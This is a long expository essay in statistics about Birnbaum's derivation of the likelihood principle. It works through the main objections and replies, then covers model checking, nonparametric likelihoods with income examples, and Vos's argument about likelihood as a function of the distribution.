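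In exchange, conditionality has to hold for biased coins as well as fair ones, which is a mild requirement. In the textbook version of the two instruments, the accurate one is available only 20% of the time, and Rougier finds it just as evident as with a fair coin that one should analyse the reading according to the instrument used. Other derivations rely even more on conditionality. Berger and Wolpert cite one from 1986, by Michael Evans, Donald Fraser and Georges Monette, that uses a generalised conditionality principle and no sufficiency principle.

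### The converse

The likelihood principle also implies both premises. For conditionality, the outcome (j, x) of the mixture has probability ½ fⱼ(x | θ), and the outcome x of Eⱼ alone has probability fⱼ(x | θ). These probabilities differ only by the constant factor ½, so by the likelihood principle the two outcomes carry the same evidence about θ.

For sufficiency, suppose T is sufficient in E and T(x) = T(x′). By the factorisation theorem, the probabilities of x and x′ share the same factor involving θ, so their likelihoods are proportional and, by the likelihood principle, they provide the same evidence. The likelihood principle is therefore equivalent to sufficiency and conditionality together, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them.

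The first half of the converse holds for any ancillary statistic, not only a coin toss. If a is the statistic's value and y is the rest of the data, the probability of the whole is p(a) f(y | a, θ), where p(a) does not depend on θ. So the likelihood principle requires the same inference whether or not one treats a as known in advance. A statistician who began by agreeing to ignore a fair coin must therefore condition on every ancillary statistic, including the gap between the faulty instrument's two readings and the number of Fisher's plants that germinated.

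A further step, also in Berger and Wolpert, leads to the claim that the likelihood function contains all the evidence. Any outcome x of E defines a cruder experiment that records only whether x occurred. "Yes" has probability f(x | θ), and "no" has probability 1 − f(x | θ). "Yes" has the same likelihood function as x, so it provides the same evidence. The cruder experiment is determined by f(x | θ), so no other feature of E can affect the evidence. For the plan of twelve tosses, all that matters is that exactly nine heads occurred and that this had probability 220 θ⁹(1 − θ)³.

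### What the proof takes as given

Both experiments need a stated model. The calculation of c/(1 + c) uses f₁ and f₂ at every θ, and the value of 0.8 for the coin data depends on the tosses being independent with a constant probability of heads. If the statistician doubts this, Berger and Wolpert require her to extend θ to cover the other models she considers possible. That may not be a satisfactory answer when she has no full model.

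The experiments must also share one parameter. Suppose the two plans used different coins, with probabilities of heads θ₁ and θ₂. The probability that nine heads and three tails came from the twelve-toss plan is 0.95 if θ₁ is 0.75 and θ₂ is 0.5, but 0.45 if the values are swapped. Merging the outcomes then discards information about the coins, so T is no longer sufficient and the proof fails. For a similar reason, the choice between the experiments must not depend on θ. If an experimenter picks a design because she suspects that θ is small, her choice reveals something about her beliefs, which choosing by a fair coin toss would not.

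The simple form of the proof applies to discrete data. With a continuous measurement, every exact value has probability zero, so a statistic that merges any two values is technically sufficient. The sufficiency principle, applied without care, would then make all outcomes equivalent. Berger and Wolpert take this problem from Basu and the statistician V. M. Joshi. They agree with Basu that discrete experiments are enough for questions of principle, because real instruments record to finite precision. They also prove a more general version that covers continuous data and can fail only on a set of outcomes with probability zero.

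Finally, the proof treats evidence as a single function of the pair (E, x). Birnbaum applies both sufficiency and conditionality to the mixture outcome (1, x₁), and his chain of equalities holds only if Ev(E*, (1, x₁)) means the same thing both times. Peña and Berger make this explicit in their definition of Ev. The equalities can then be linked, even though neither premise alone connects the two ends of the chain. Some later critics object to this step, and others to the premises.

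The proof requires very little else of Ev. Berger and Wolpert allow it to be a collection of measures, and to depend on prior information or on the losses in a decision. Durbin observed that nobody can disprove the theorem in the ordinary way, because Birnbaum left Ev undefined. He added that the theorem is trivially true if Ev means the likelihood function from the start.

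## Objections to the derivation and the replies

Dawid's *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"* (2014) lists three options for frequentists who dislike Birnbaum's conclusion: restricting one of the premises, accepting the conclusion, or looking for a mistake in the proof. Dawid believes the proof has no mistake, but critics have attacked nearly every step.

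### Limits on conditioning

In the proof as applied to the nine heads and three tails, the statistician uses sufficiency to delete the name of her plan from the record, then uses conditionality to treat the result as coming from that plan. Durbin objected that she cannot condition on something she has deleted. If the evidence depends on the data only through the minimal sufficient statistic, then anything she conditions on should be part of that statistic.

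Durbin therefore proposed a modified conditionality principle that applies only when the minimal sufficient statistic shows which experiment the coin selected. For nine heads and three tails, the statistic has the same value under both plans, so the modified principle does not apply. The equalities linking the mixture to the two separate experiments are then no longer justified, and the proof fails. Durbin thought his version was close to what most statisticians mean by conditional inference, but did not insist that it was correct.

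The modified principle treats similar results differently. Suppose an experimenter plans either to toss a coin twelve times or to toss it until the third tail. If she gets eight heads and four tails, the counts alone show that she planned twelve tosses, since the other plan would have ended at the third tail, and she may condition on her plan. But nine heads and three tails could have come from either plan, so she may not condition on it, even though she still knows which one she followed.

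Savage, who accepted the likelihood principle, criticised Durbin's proposal in the next article of the same journal. Birnbaum, who by then rejected the likelihood principle, had the opposite complaint, replying that the modified principle was still "too strong" (quoted in Mayo 2014, *Rejoinder*). He thought it implied too much of the likelihood principle to be compatible with standard non-Bayesian methods.

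In 1975 John Kalbfleisch proposed a different restriction. He distinguished experimental ancillaries, which are part of how the experiment was run, from mathematical ancillaries, which need only have a distribution that does not depend on θ. The coin that selects one of Cox's two instruments is an experimental ancillary. According to *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?* (Evans, 2013), Kalbfleisch wanted the conditionality principle to cover only experimental ancillaries. The coin in Birnbaum's proof is imaginary, since the experimenter picked a plan and carried it out.

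Birnbaum deliberately used an imaginary coin because, as Mayo points out, earlier proofs covered only actual mixtures and he wanted a result for all experiments. This part of the objection also looks weak because anyone could actually toss a coin to choose between the two plans, and the toss would then be an experimental ancillary. But Kalbfleisch also objects to the order of the steps. He would condition on the selected plan before applying sufficiency, which leaves only one plan and no second outcome to merge with the observed one.

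A frequentist who ignores mathematical ancillaries can report a misleading confidence level. The gap between the two readings of the faulty instrument is such an ancillary. Nobody sets it, but a statistician who ignores it will report 75% confidence even when she knows the answer for certain. Evans (2014) makes the same point in *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"*, using other examples in which conditioning seems essential although no physical stage of the experiment corresponds to the ancillary.

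Peña and Berger show that even the full class of ancillaries can be too narrow a set of statistics to condition on. Suppose the faulty instrument reads too high with probability ½ + θε instead of ½, where ε is a known number. The two readings then differ with probability ½ − 2θ²ε², which depends on θ, so the gap between them is no longer ancillary, even if ε is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. But when the readings differ, θ is still certain to be their midpoint. A frequentist who conditions only on ancillaries would have to stop conditioning on the gap because of a change too small to detect.

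Restrictions also fail to pick out a single ancillary. Peña and Berger cite examples by Basu in which several ancillaries satisfy the proposed conditions, and know of no version of the conditions that always determines which one to use. Dawid accepts that restricting a premise is logically sound but says it "reeks of adhockery". He also suggests some unwelcome consequences, including the irrelevance of stopping rules, may follow from the weakened premises anyway.

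### Two premises and two sampling distributions

In 1986, Evans, Fraser and Monette argued that the proof's premises conflict. The proof uses sufficiency to discard the name of the plan as irrelevant, then uses conditionality to treat the same name as highly relevant. Mayo built on this kind of objection to argue that the proof's logic is faulty.

Suppose the experimenter tossed until the third tail. On Mayo's account of conditionality, the experimenter should use the sampling distribution of that plan, which gives a p-value of 0.033, and should not average over a plan that wasn't followed. Sufficiency applies inside the mixture, to someone who knows only that one of the plans produced nine heads and three tails. That person may average the two p-values and report 0.053 whichever plan was used. Mayo sees no conflict because the two instructions apply to people with different information.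 If so, both principles hold even though the p-values of the separate experiments still differ, at 0.033 and 0.073.

To derive the likelihood principle, Birnbaum needs the inference within the mixture to equal the inference within each separate experiment. For these p-values, 0.053 would have to equal both 0.033 and 0.073. Mayo concludes that the argument is either unsound, because it requires following two incompatible instructions at once, or circular, because it assumes that conditioning never makes a difference. She adds that a real coin toss would not help, since experimenters would still have to condition on the plan they followed.

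Dawid replies that Mayo has changed the premise. Under Cox's advice about the two instruments, the statistician replaces the mixture's answer with the answer for the instrument used. Birnbaum's principle only requires the two answers to be equal, so she could also satisfy it by changing her answer for the single instrument to match the mixture's. Dawid agrees with Mayo that the likelihood principle does not follow from sufficiency and Cox's advice, but considers this irrelevant to Birnbaum's theorem.

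In her rejoinder, Mayo insists that she used Birnbaum's own definition. Under that definition, the statistician must ignore the structure of the mixture, and Mayo takes this to rule out any analysis that uses that structure. She grants that one can regard the step from the premises to the likelihood principle as a theorem, but she denies that anyone can use the theorem to establish the principle without a false or question-begging premise.

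Birnbaum's later comments support Dawid's reading of the 1962 paper. In a passage from 1975 that Mayo quotes, Birnbaum blamed his "unqualified equivalence formulation of conditionality" for leading him to "the monster of the likelihood axiom". He does seem to have stated the premise as an equality, though he later regretted it.

Peña and Berger explain the disagreement by distinguishing the output of a statistical method from the inference a person finally draws. In Mayo's version, sufficiency applies to the output, and the averaging method satisfies it by returning 0.053 for both outcomes of the mixture. Conditionality applies to the final inference, which is 0.033 or 0.073 and so satisfies that principle too. If both principles applied to the same thing, neither the conditional p-values nor the average could satisfy both.

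This diagnosis is convincing. Mayo describes a coherent way to do statistics: identify the experiment that produced the data, and apply sufficiency only within it. But this weakens sufficiency much as Kalbfleisch did, and does not reveal an error in the proof. A frequentist who adopts her approach rejects one of Birnbaum's premises for a reason, which is consistent with the theorem.

### Relations and chains

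Evans has a more abstract objection. Each of Birnbaum's two premises makes certain pairs of results equivalent. The likelihood principle makes more pairs equivalent than the premises do between them, and Evans asks what justifies the extra ones.

Evans treats each principle as a relation, meaning a set of pairs. For example, "having a common factor greater than 1" is a relation between whole numbers. It holds between 2 and 6, and between 6 and 3, but not between 2 and 3, so it is not transitive. Adding a pair for the two ends of every chain makes it transitive, and the result is called the equivalence closure. Here the closure connects every whole number above 1 to every other, because any two numbers share factors with their product, so it no longer distinguishes pairs that have a common factor from pairs that don't. Evans warns that a closure may have lost the meaning of the relation it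 came from.

In the statistical case, the relations connect pairs (E, x), where E is an experiment and x is an outcome. The likelihood relation connects pairs with proportional likelihood functions. It is transitive, and so is the sufficiency relation. The conditionality relation connects an outcome of an experiment with the same outcome of the smaller experiment obtained by conditioning on an ancillary, and it is not transitive.

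Lincovil Curivil and Patriota give a small example with two experiments, here called F and G, and two possible values of θ.

| Probability of the outcome | x in F | y in F | u in G | v in G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If θ = 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| If θ = 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Outcomes x and u are both twice as probable under θ = 2 as under θ = 1, so their likelihoods are proportional. But no single use of sufficiency or conditionality connects them, because neither experiment has an ancillary worth conditioning on or two outcomes that a sufficient statistic could merge. The p-value against θ = 1 is 0.1 for x and 0.2 for u.

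Lincovil Curivil and Patriota then give a method for joining any two such outcomes in four conditioning steps. For F, the method adds two new outcomes, s and t, to make a larger experiment.

| Probability in the larger experiment | x | y | s | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If θ = 1 | 1/30 | 9/30 | 14/30 | 6/30 |
| If θ = 2 | 2/30 | 8/30 | 13/30 | 7/30 |

The event "x or y" has probability 10/30 for either value of θ, so whether it happens is ancillary, and conditioning on it recovers F. But the event "x or s" also has a constant probability, 15/30. Conditioning on it gives a different experiment, H, in which x has probability 1/15 if θ = 1 and 2/15 if θ = 2.

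The same recipe enlarges G. The outcomes u, v, s and t have probabilities 1/30, 4/30, 14/30 and 11/30 if θ = 1, and 2/30, 3/30, 13/30 and 12/30 if θ = 2. Conditioning on "u or v" recovers G, while conditioning on "u or s" gives H again, with u in place of x. This completes a chain from x in F to u in G, through the larger version of F, then H, then the larger version of G.

Every step in the chain uses conditionality without relying on sufficiency. Evans used a similar construction to prove the general result that the closure of the conditionality relation is exactly the likelihood relation, which makes sufficiency redundant. Mayo notes that by 1972 Birnbaum could already replace sufficiency with a weaker requirement about mathematically equivalent outcomes.

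Durbin's restriction does not break this chain either. In the larger experiment, no two outcomes have proportional likelihoods, so the minimal sufficient statistic is the outcome itself. Both ancillaries are functions of it, as Durbin requires, and the same is true in the larger version of G. Birnbaum was therefore right that the modified principle implies more than a frequentist can accept, and Evans similarly concludes that Durbin's point "doesn't save the day".

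Evans blames the conditionality principle. A frequentist who observes x in the larger experiment gets a p-value of 0.1 if she conditions on "x or y", 0.067 if she conditions on "x or s", and 0.033 if she does not condition. She cannot condition on both events, because that would identify the outcome, which is not ancillary. In Evans's own example of competing ancillaries, if θ = 1, the maximum likelihood estimate is correct with probability 1/2 given one ancillary and 1/3 given the other. Accepting the closure means accepting that the choice between ancillaries does not matter, which few frequentists would do.

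Evans discusses a possible repair, which is to condition only on what all the maximal ancillaries have in common. An ancillary is maximal if making it any more detailed would stop it from being ancillary. In the larger experiment the two ancillaries have nothing in common, so the repair would leave the p-value at 0.033. Evans is unsure whether frequentists would find this attractive. He is a Bayesian and is not trying to rescue their approach. He thinks that a proper prior and the rules of conditional probability already justify a form of the likelihood principle, so Birnbaum's argument is unnecessary.

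### What the Lean proofs settle

Peña and Berger justify the extra pairs by pointing out that Ev is a function. If F and the larger experiment give equal values at x, and the larger experiment and H do too, then F and H must give equal values. Anyone who rejects the equality between the first and last experiments in such a chain must therefore reject one of the equalities that connect them.

They also deny that sufficiency is redundant in Birnbaum's own proof, which needs conditionality only for a fair coin toss between two experiments. Under this restriction, the only additional equalities are between mixtures in which the coin selected the same experiment and that experiment gave the same result. Getting from one plan to the other then requires sufficiency. This is a good reply to Evans, who calls the theorem "almost vacuous" because it depends on a flaw in conditionality, the existence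 of competing ancillaries. The coin proof does not use competing ancillaries.

The mathematics is no longer in doubt. Lincovil Curivil and Patriota used Lean to verify Birnbaum's theorem and counterparts of all ten numbered results in Evans's paper, with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra helping with the formal proofs. These results include the one that conditionality for every ancillary is enough to give the likelihood principle. Their finite setting excludes the plan of tossing until the third tail, because that plan has no upper limit on the number of tosses. But Evans's argument needs only discrete outcomes, so it covers that plan.

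Lean cannot determine whether a single function Ev is the right way to represent evidence, which Lincovil Curivil and Patriota regard as the remaining issue. They mention an alternative from the statisticians Sture Holm and Ole Barndorff-Nielsen, who replace Birnbaum's equalities with an ordering, so that conditioning improves an analysis instead of leaving the evidence unchanged. Under this ordering, the chain would fail at its first turn because F and H could both be improvements on the larger experiment without being equal to each other, just as two people can both be taller than a third without being the same height.

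An ordering fits Cox's reasons for conditioning better than an equality does, because he thought the analysis for the instrument used was better than one that averages over the instruments. But the ordering does not determine which improvement a frequentist in the larger experiment should choose. Lincovil Curivil and Patriota leave developing such a theory to future work.

The philosopher Greg Gandenberger published a new proof of the likelihood principle in 2015. Evans, who had seen an earlier version, says that it avoids some of the objections to Birnbaum's. But the new proof is unlikely to end the dispute, because any proof that uses equalities between some pairs of results to derive equalities between others has to join them into chains, and someone who prefers an ordering will object to that.

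### Birnbaum's change of mind

In 1969 the geneticist and statistician A. W. F. Edwards defended likelihood in *Nature* and credited Birnbaum with analysing its attractions. Birnbaum (1970) replied in *Statistical Methods in Scientific Inference* that he was no longer one of likelihood's "modern exponents". He regretted having published nothing about his change of mind between 1962 and late 1969.

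Edwards had described likelihood as the one rock in a shifting scene. Birnbaum thought the description fitted what he called the confidence concept, which is how most people interpret tests and confidence limits. This concept includes the control of misleading evidence that he had come to require. He thought most statisticians avoided likelihood and Bayesian methods mainly because those methods lack such control. He admitted that the confidence concept was not fully formalised and borrowed from theories that contradict each other. For example, it kept sufficiency and some applications of conditionality but took its error probabilities from the Neyman–Pearson theory of testing.

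Mayo sees evidence in Birnbaum's 1972 paper that he had noticed a gap in the proof. But the objections he stated most clearly were to the lack of error control and, later, to his own statement of conditionality as an unqualified equality. Both are reasons to reject a premise of the theorem even if the derivation is correct.

By 1968 Birnbaum found the likelihood principle plausible only when there are two possible parameter values, both fixed before the data are seen. Likelihood ratios do control error in that case. The outcomes that are at least k times as probable under the false value as under the true one have a total probability of at most 1 under the false value, and therefore at most 1/k under the true value. So the data will favour the false value by at least 100 to one no more than 1% of the time. This bound no longer holds if one picks the best-fitting rival value after seeing the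 data.

### The measurement that always looks perfect

Birnbaum illustrated the danger in 1969 with a single measurement x of an unknown whole number μ. The instrument is either perfect or very imprecise. If it is perfect (σ = 0), x always equals μ. If it is imprecise (σ = 100), x can differ from μ by up to 99 in either direction, and each value of x in that range has probability (100 − |x − μ|)/10,000. The unknown parameter is the pair (μ, σ).

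Suppose the instrument reads 17. The pair μ = 17 and σ = 0, which describes a perfect instrument, gives this reading probability 1. No pair with σ = 100, which describes an imprecise instrument, gives it a probability above 0.01. The likelihood of the first pair is therefore at least 100 times that of any pair with an imprecise instrument. Any other reading would have led to the same result. So if the instrument is in fact imprecise, the likelihood ratios will, with probability one, appear to show that it is perfect.

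The example became influential. The philosopher Ian Hacking, who had formulated the law of likelihood, cited a variant when he explained why he had lost faith in the law. Barnard stated the general worry in 1972: for any result, one can propose the determinist hypothesis that things had to turn out exactly as they did, and this hypothesis will always have the highest likelihood.

Lew (2015), in *The likelihood principle does not entail a 'sure thing'*, argues that Birnbaum answered the wrong question. Birnbaum's likelihood function compares pairs of values for μ and σ, but the allegedly misleading conclusion is about σ alone. This makes μ a nuisance parameter, which the analysis has to deal with before drawing a conclusion about σ.

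Lew compares the problem to one with two urns. One contains 10,000 balls of a single colour. The other contains 100 balls of that colour and 9,900 balls in 200 other colours. Nobody knows which colour the urns share. Someone draws one ball from one of the urns, and it is blue. This does not help identify the urn, since blue might be the shared colour or one of the others.

A single reading of 17 is also uninformative about the instrument's precision. Lew gets this result by counting the distinct values in the sample. A single measurement always gives one distinct value, so the likelihood ratio between σ = 0 (a perfect instrument) and σ = 100 is 1. Summing the likelihood over all values of μ with equal weights gives the same answer. With two measurements, different readings prove that the instrument is imprecise, while equal readings favour a perfect one by 150 to one.

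This is a good answer to the claim that the likelihood principle forces people to believe in perfect instruments. The principle does not require anyone to choose the best-supported pair and then read off its value of σ. But the remedy also comes from outside the principle, which does not require counting distinct values or giving every μ equal weight. A Bayesian has a prior for this purpose, whereas someone who relies on likelihood alone needs a further rule for nuisance parameters.

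Part of Birnbaum's complaint also survives. Suppose the truth is μ = 0 and σ = 100, and the instrument reads 17. The likelihood ratio still favours the false pair μ = 17 and σ = 0 over the true pair by about 120 to one, and whatever the reading, some false pair will be favoured by at least 100 to one. If someone had named the pair with μ = 17 in advance, the chance of a reading that supported it would have been 0.0083. The likelihood ratio is the same whether the pair was named before or after the reading, so the likelihood principle leaves out this difference in timing, which Birnbaum in his later years and error statisticians today count as part of the evidence.

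## Whether the principle applies without a specified model

Birnbaum's condition for equal evidence is that two densities satisfy f(x, θ) = c g(y, θ) at every value of θ, so checking it requires a density for each value. The philosopher Fletcher (2013), in *Model Verification and the Likelihood Principle*, points out that Birnbaum acknowledged this in 1962 by limiting his discussion to "models whose adequacy is postulated and is not in question". Berger and Wolpert also start from a density for each θ, and they ask a statistician who doubts her model to enlarge θ until it covers everything she considers possible.

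Yet Birnbaum expected the principle to have radical consequences for everyday practice, where hardly any model is beyond question. Some discussants of his paper objected. Irwin Bross said that the adequacy of a model is always in question, and that testing it is often the main point of a study. Oscar Kempthorne thought that no actual situation has an adequate model, in which case the principle would never apply. George Box replied that an idealised model can still be adequate. This is reasonable, but someone then has to check the model, and the usual checks seem to violate the likelihood principle.

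### Checking the model

Suppose ten tosses of a coin give six heads followed by four tails. If the tosses are independent, the likelihood function is θ⁶(1 − θ)⁴, the same as for the more jumbled sequence with six heads, so the two sequences provide the same evidence about θ. But most people who saw HHHHHHTTTT would doubt that the tosses were independent. A simple check supports them. Given six heads, all 210 orders are equally probable under the model, and only two keep the heads together and the tails together, so the probability of such an orderly result is 2/210, or 0.0095.

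This calculation uses 209 orders that did not occur. In a standard textbook, George Casella and Roger Berger write that a similar practice, examining residuals, "immediately violates the Sufficiency Principle" and the likelihood principle too. They conclude that one must be comfortable with the model before considering either principle. Mayo (2012), in *Failing to Apply vs Violating the Likelihood Principle*, accepts their conclusion but objects to the word "violates", because someone who is still testing the model cannot yet apply the principle, which is different from breaking it. Evans partly blames Birnbaum's theorem for the confusion. He has heard people say that checking a model, or checking whether a prior conflicts with the data, breaks the likelihood principle and so should not be done. He regards both checks as necessary.

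The factorisation theorem shows why Evans and Mayo are right. Comparisons between values of θ use only the factor that involves θ, while the check on the coin uses only the distribution of the sequence given the number of heads, which is the same for every θ. Evans suggests checks of this kind, as well as checks based on the distribution of an ancillary statistic.

One of Fletcher's examples models the measurements as normal with unknown mean μ and variance 1. Two data sets have the same average but sample variances of about 1 and about 100. With ten measurements in each, the two likelihood functions for μ differ by a constant factor of more than 10¹⁹³. That factor doesn't affect a comparison between two values of μ, and it makes no difference under the likelihood principle. But it is the part of the likelihood that shows how badly the second data set fits the model at every μ.

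In Fletcher and Jinn (2013), *U-Phil*, Jinn nevertheless considered the matter unsettled. One reason for doubt is that a statistician can treat the choice of model as another parameter, and the principle then seems to govern that choice too. When Box defended checks based on sampling distributions in 1980, the Bayesians Dennis Lindley and Anthony O'Hagan wanted him to compare explicit alternative models instead. For the coin, an alternative might be that each toss after the first repeats the previous one with probability 0.9. This model gives HHHHHHTTTT a probability of 0.0215, 18 times the highest probability that any coin with independent tosses can give it. The comparison uses only the sequence that occurred, so it obeys the likelihood principle.

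This works less well if the true model is not on the list. Suppose the tosses alternate perfectly, HTHTHTHTHT. A fair coin with independent tosses makes this sequence about two million times as probable as the repeating coin does, so the comparison overwhelmingly favours independence. But if the tosses are independent, the probability of perfect alternation given five heads is only 2/252, or 0.008. Box made the same point with names. It may be a million times more probable that the first man he meets is called John Smith than Jeremiah Hezekiah Bramblebottom, but he can infer little from this about his chance of meeting a John Smith. He found it astonishing that anyone could think they knew all the possible models in a real investigation.

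When they check a model, some Bayesians therefore use outcomes that did not occur. In a posterior predictive check, the statistician draws a value of θ from the posterior, simulates a new data set with it, and repeats this many times to see whether the real data look unusual. With a uniform prior and the sequence HHHHHHTTTT, about 6% of the simulated sequences have at most one switch between heads and tails, as the real sequence does. This is weaker evidence against the model than the 0.0095 above, partly because some of the simulated coins nearly always land heads and so rarely switch.

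A more serious objection, from Fletcher, is that if checking the model is a separate task, the evidence about θ does not reflect how well the model did in the check. The orderly sequence and the jumbled one still count as equal evidence about the coin, although the first gives good reason to distrust the model. A rule that accepts or rejects the model outright doesn't solve this, since adequacy comes in degrees and any cut-off is partly conventional. Fletcher concludes that the likelihood principle cannot constrain every measure of evidence. He suggests treating it as an ideal that people approach as they come to accept the model, or as the definition of one kind of evidence among several.

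This seems right, and it counts against the slogan that the likelihood function contains everything one can learn from the data, but not against Birnbaum's principle, which concerns only what the data show about θ if the model is adequate.

### When there is no likelihood function to compare

In the discussion of Birnbaum's paper, Barnard suggested that significance tests arise where there is a single hypothesis and no parameter space, and that the likelihood principle belongs where there is a parameter space. If so, the principle does not apply when the model is missing. This logic is hard to fault, because the principle is a conditional statement that if two likelihood functions are proportional, then the evidence is the same. Lee and Nelder have spent years extending likelihood methods, but in *Rejoinder: Likelihood Inference for Models with Unobservables* (2009) they count it as a drawback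 that these methods give no guidance when the model is wrong.

However, a statistician can lack a likelihood function for one quantity and have one for another. Suppose she assumes only that she samples households independently from a town with income distribution P, and she wants to know the mean of P. The mean alone does not determine the probability of her sample, so it has no likelihood function. Now suppose that she planned to sample three households, while a colleague planned to stop at the first income of £40,000 or more. Both record incomes of £20,000, £30,000 and £40,000, in that order and to the nearest pound. Whatever P is, both samples have probability

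P(20,000) × P(30,000) × P(40,000).

The two results therefore have the same likelihood function, with P as the parameter. The likelihood principle implies that they carry the same evidence about P, and so about its mean. The stopping rule does not affect this evidence, even though no shape was assumed for the income distribution.

So the likelihood principle can apply to a partly specified model, provided that the parameter includes the unspecified part. The principle is inapplicable only when the statistician assigns no probabilities to the data, for example when she specifies only a loss function, as in the loss-based posteriors that McAlinn and Takanashi assess.

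### Whether the principle demands a model

Some Bayesians would say that a statistician without a model needs to specify one, because a Bayesian calculation requires a probability for the data at each value of the parameter. According to *Philosophical foundations of statistics* (2026), Berger and Wolpert argue that the likelihood principle "nearly" leads to Bayesian inference, as the only approach that really satisfies it.

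The likelihood principle by itself creates no such duty, just as a rule that parcels of equal weight cost the same to post gives nobody a reason to post one. The duty comes from the further Bayesian premise that one should express all uncertainty as probability. Lee and Nelder reject this premise because science is open-ended, and one cannot assign probabilities to models that nobody has thought of yet.

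A model adopted only to satisfy the principle can also do harm. Suppose the statistician picks an exponential distribution for incomes, with mean θ. The likelihood of three incomes is then

θ⁻³ exp(−(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/θ),

which depends only on their sum. Incomes of £20,000, £30,000 and £40,000 therefore carry the same evidence about θ as incomes of £10,000, £10,000 and £70,000. If she picks a lognormal distribution instead, the two samples are not equivalent, and her best estimates of the median are £28,800 for the first and £19,100 for the second. She has applied the principle correctly both times, but whether the two samples agree depends on a choice she made for no good reason.

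The Bayesian advice to specify alternatives is much better when the analyst has real beliefs about them. Someone who suspects that a coin tends to repeat itself will learn more by adding a parameter for repetition than by calculating how surprising the sequence is. Berger and Wolpert recommend explicit alternatives for this reason, although they allow that tests without alternatives might be legitimate.

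### The whole distribution as the parameter

The statistician can keep P itself as the parameter instead of picking a shape. The two stopping rules were equivalent because P was the parameter. Keeping P satisfies the principle's formal condition, but she also needs to learn something about the town from the likelihood function.

For the same three incomes, the likelihood is highest when P puts probability 1/3 on each, which gives (1/3)³ = 1/27, or 0.0370. The mean of this distribution is £30,000. If 1% of the probability is moved to an income of £1 million, each observed income keeps a probability of 0.33, and the likelihood is 0.33³ = 0.0359, which is 0.97 of the maximum. But the mean rises to £39,700. If the 1% goes on an income of £1 billion instead, the likelihood is the same, and the mean is above £10 million.

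Moving a smaller share of the probability to a larger income can produce any higher mean while barely lowering the likelihood. The likelihood function therefore provides no evidence against even an absurdly high mean. Sampling more households does not help. With a thousand distinct incomes, moving one part in 100,000 of the probability to an arbitrarily large income leaves the likelihood at 0.99 of its maximum.

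Other features of the town do better. One can compare claims about P by finding, for each claim, the most probable explanation of the sample that is consistent with it.

| Claim about incomes in the town | Highest likelihood consistent with the claim, relative to the maximum |
|---|---|
| The mean is at least £1 million | As close to 1 as one likes |
| The mean is at most £10,000 | 1/24 |
| The median is above £40,000 | 1/8 |

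For the median to be above £40,000, at least half the probability must lie above all three observed incomes. That leaves at most half to divide among them, so the likelihood is at most (1/6)³, an eighth of (1/3)³. A low mean also limits the likelihood, because incomes cannot be negative. If the mean is £10,000, the likelihood is highest when P puts 1/6, 1/9 and 1/12 on the three observed incomes and the rest on zero.

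So the whole-distribution approach gives a usable answer about the median, but only a one-sided one about the mean. A known upper limit on incomes would help bound the mean from above, as would allowing P to put probability only on observed values, as empirical likelihood usually does. A prior can also rule out strange distributions, but the data will hardly correct it. The data multiply the odds of the town with an extra 1% of millionaires, relative to the three-income town, by 0.97. A different difficulty is that facts about how the sample was drawn can drop out of this likelihood even when they matter, as in a problem due to James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov.

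The sample of incomes was still informative about the median because the statistician assumed independent draws from a single distribution P. Without such an assumption, the data provide very little information. If the parameter for ten coin tosses can be any distribution over the 1,024 possible sequences, the likelihood of a distribution is the probability it gives to the observed sequence. The distribution that makes this sequence certain has the highest likelihood, much like Barnard's determinist hypothesis, but nothing follows about an eleventh toss.

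Fletcher doubts that the likelihood principle could apply to a parameter this large, because that would require a second experiment with the same enormous parameter space and proportional likelihoods. Changing the stopping rule gives such an experiment, since the factor for the stopping rule cancels for every distribution of the sequence. The principle therefore applies, but one can learn almost nothing from the likelihood function.

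### Distributions with no common density

The income example relied on rounding to the nearest pound. If incomes can be any real number, it is no longer clear what the likelihood function of P is.

A density is defined relative to a base. A lognormal density for income is probability per pound, so its base is length along the income scale. A distribution that puts probability 1/3 on exactly £20,000 has no density of this kind, because a single point has no length. If there are only a few such points, adding a unit of weight to the base at each one fixes this. A base relative to which every distribution in a family has a density is called a dominating measure.

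The family of all distributions on the real line has no dominating measure of the usual kind. For every number, some distribution puts all its probability there, so a dominating measure would need positive weight at each of uncountably many numbers. The Radon–Nikodym theorem, which guarantees densities, requires a dominating measure that can be divided into countably many pieces of finite size, and a measure with positive weight at uncountably many points cannot be divided this way. Hence there is no single likelihood function over all distributions.

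Distributions can be compared in pairs, because any two have a common base, their sum, but a distribution concentrated on the three observed incomes is then favoured over every smooth distribution by an infinite factor. Rounding incomes to the nearest pound restores an ordinary likelihood function but doesn't make the comparison sensible. The best-fitting lognormal distribution gives the three rounded incomes a probability of about 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁴, so the likelihood favours a town in which everybody earns exactly one of those three amounts over the lognormal by about 1.4 trillion to one. Recording incomes to the nearest penny would make the ratio a million times larger.

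### Likelihood as a function of the distribution

Vos (2026) argues in *Strong Likelihood Principle* that when the parameter is a distribution, two different experiments cannot share it, so the strong principle adds nothing to the weak one.

For Vos, a likelihood function takes a distribution m for the data and returns the probability or density that m gives to the observed outcome. Its domain is the family M of distributions in the model. The parameter only labels the members of M, as inches or centimetres label lengths. Two functions can be proportional only if they have the same domain, so proportional likelihoods must come from the same family. On this view, the strong likelihood principle covers no cases that the weak principle doesn't already cover.

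Vos compares the usual reading of the likelihood principle to a law that treats fifty Canadian dollars and fifty US dollars as equal because both are called fifty dollars. In his example, one experimenter gets eight heads in twenty planned tosses, and another needs twenty tosses to reach the eighth head. The likelihood formulas are proportional in θ, the probability of heads, but the first family of distributions covers counts from 0 to 20 and the second covers counts with no upper limit. The two families also have different geometries. At θ = 0.5, the score, which is the slope of the log-likelihood, is −8 in both experiments, but the Fisher information is 80 in the first and 64 in the second. Dividing the score by the square root of the information, which removes the effect of how the distributions are labelled, gives −0.89 and −1.00.

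The obvious reply is that θ is the probability that a particular coin lands heads, not just a label, and the coin has that property before anyone decides how to toss it. The two experimenters are investigating the same coin, whereas a Canadian dollar and a US dollar are different amounts of money. A closer comparison would be one table measured with two rulers. The household survey is a clearer example because the shared parameter is the town's income distribution, a real feature of the town that is the same under both stopping plans, even though the distributions for the data differ.

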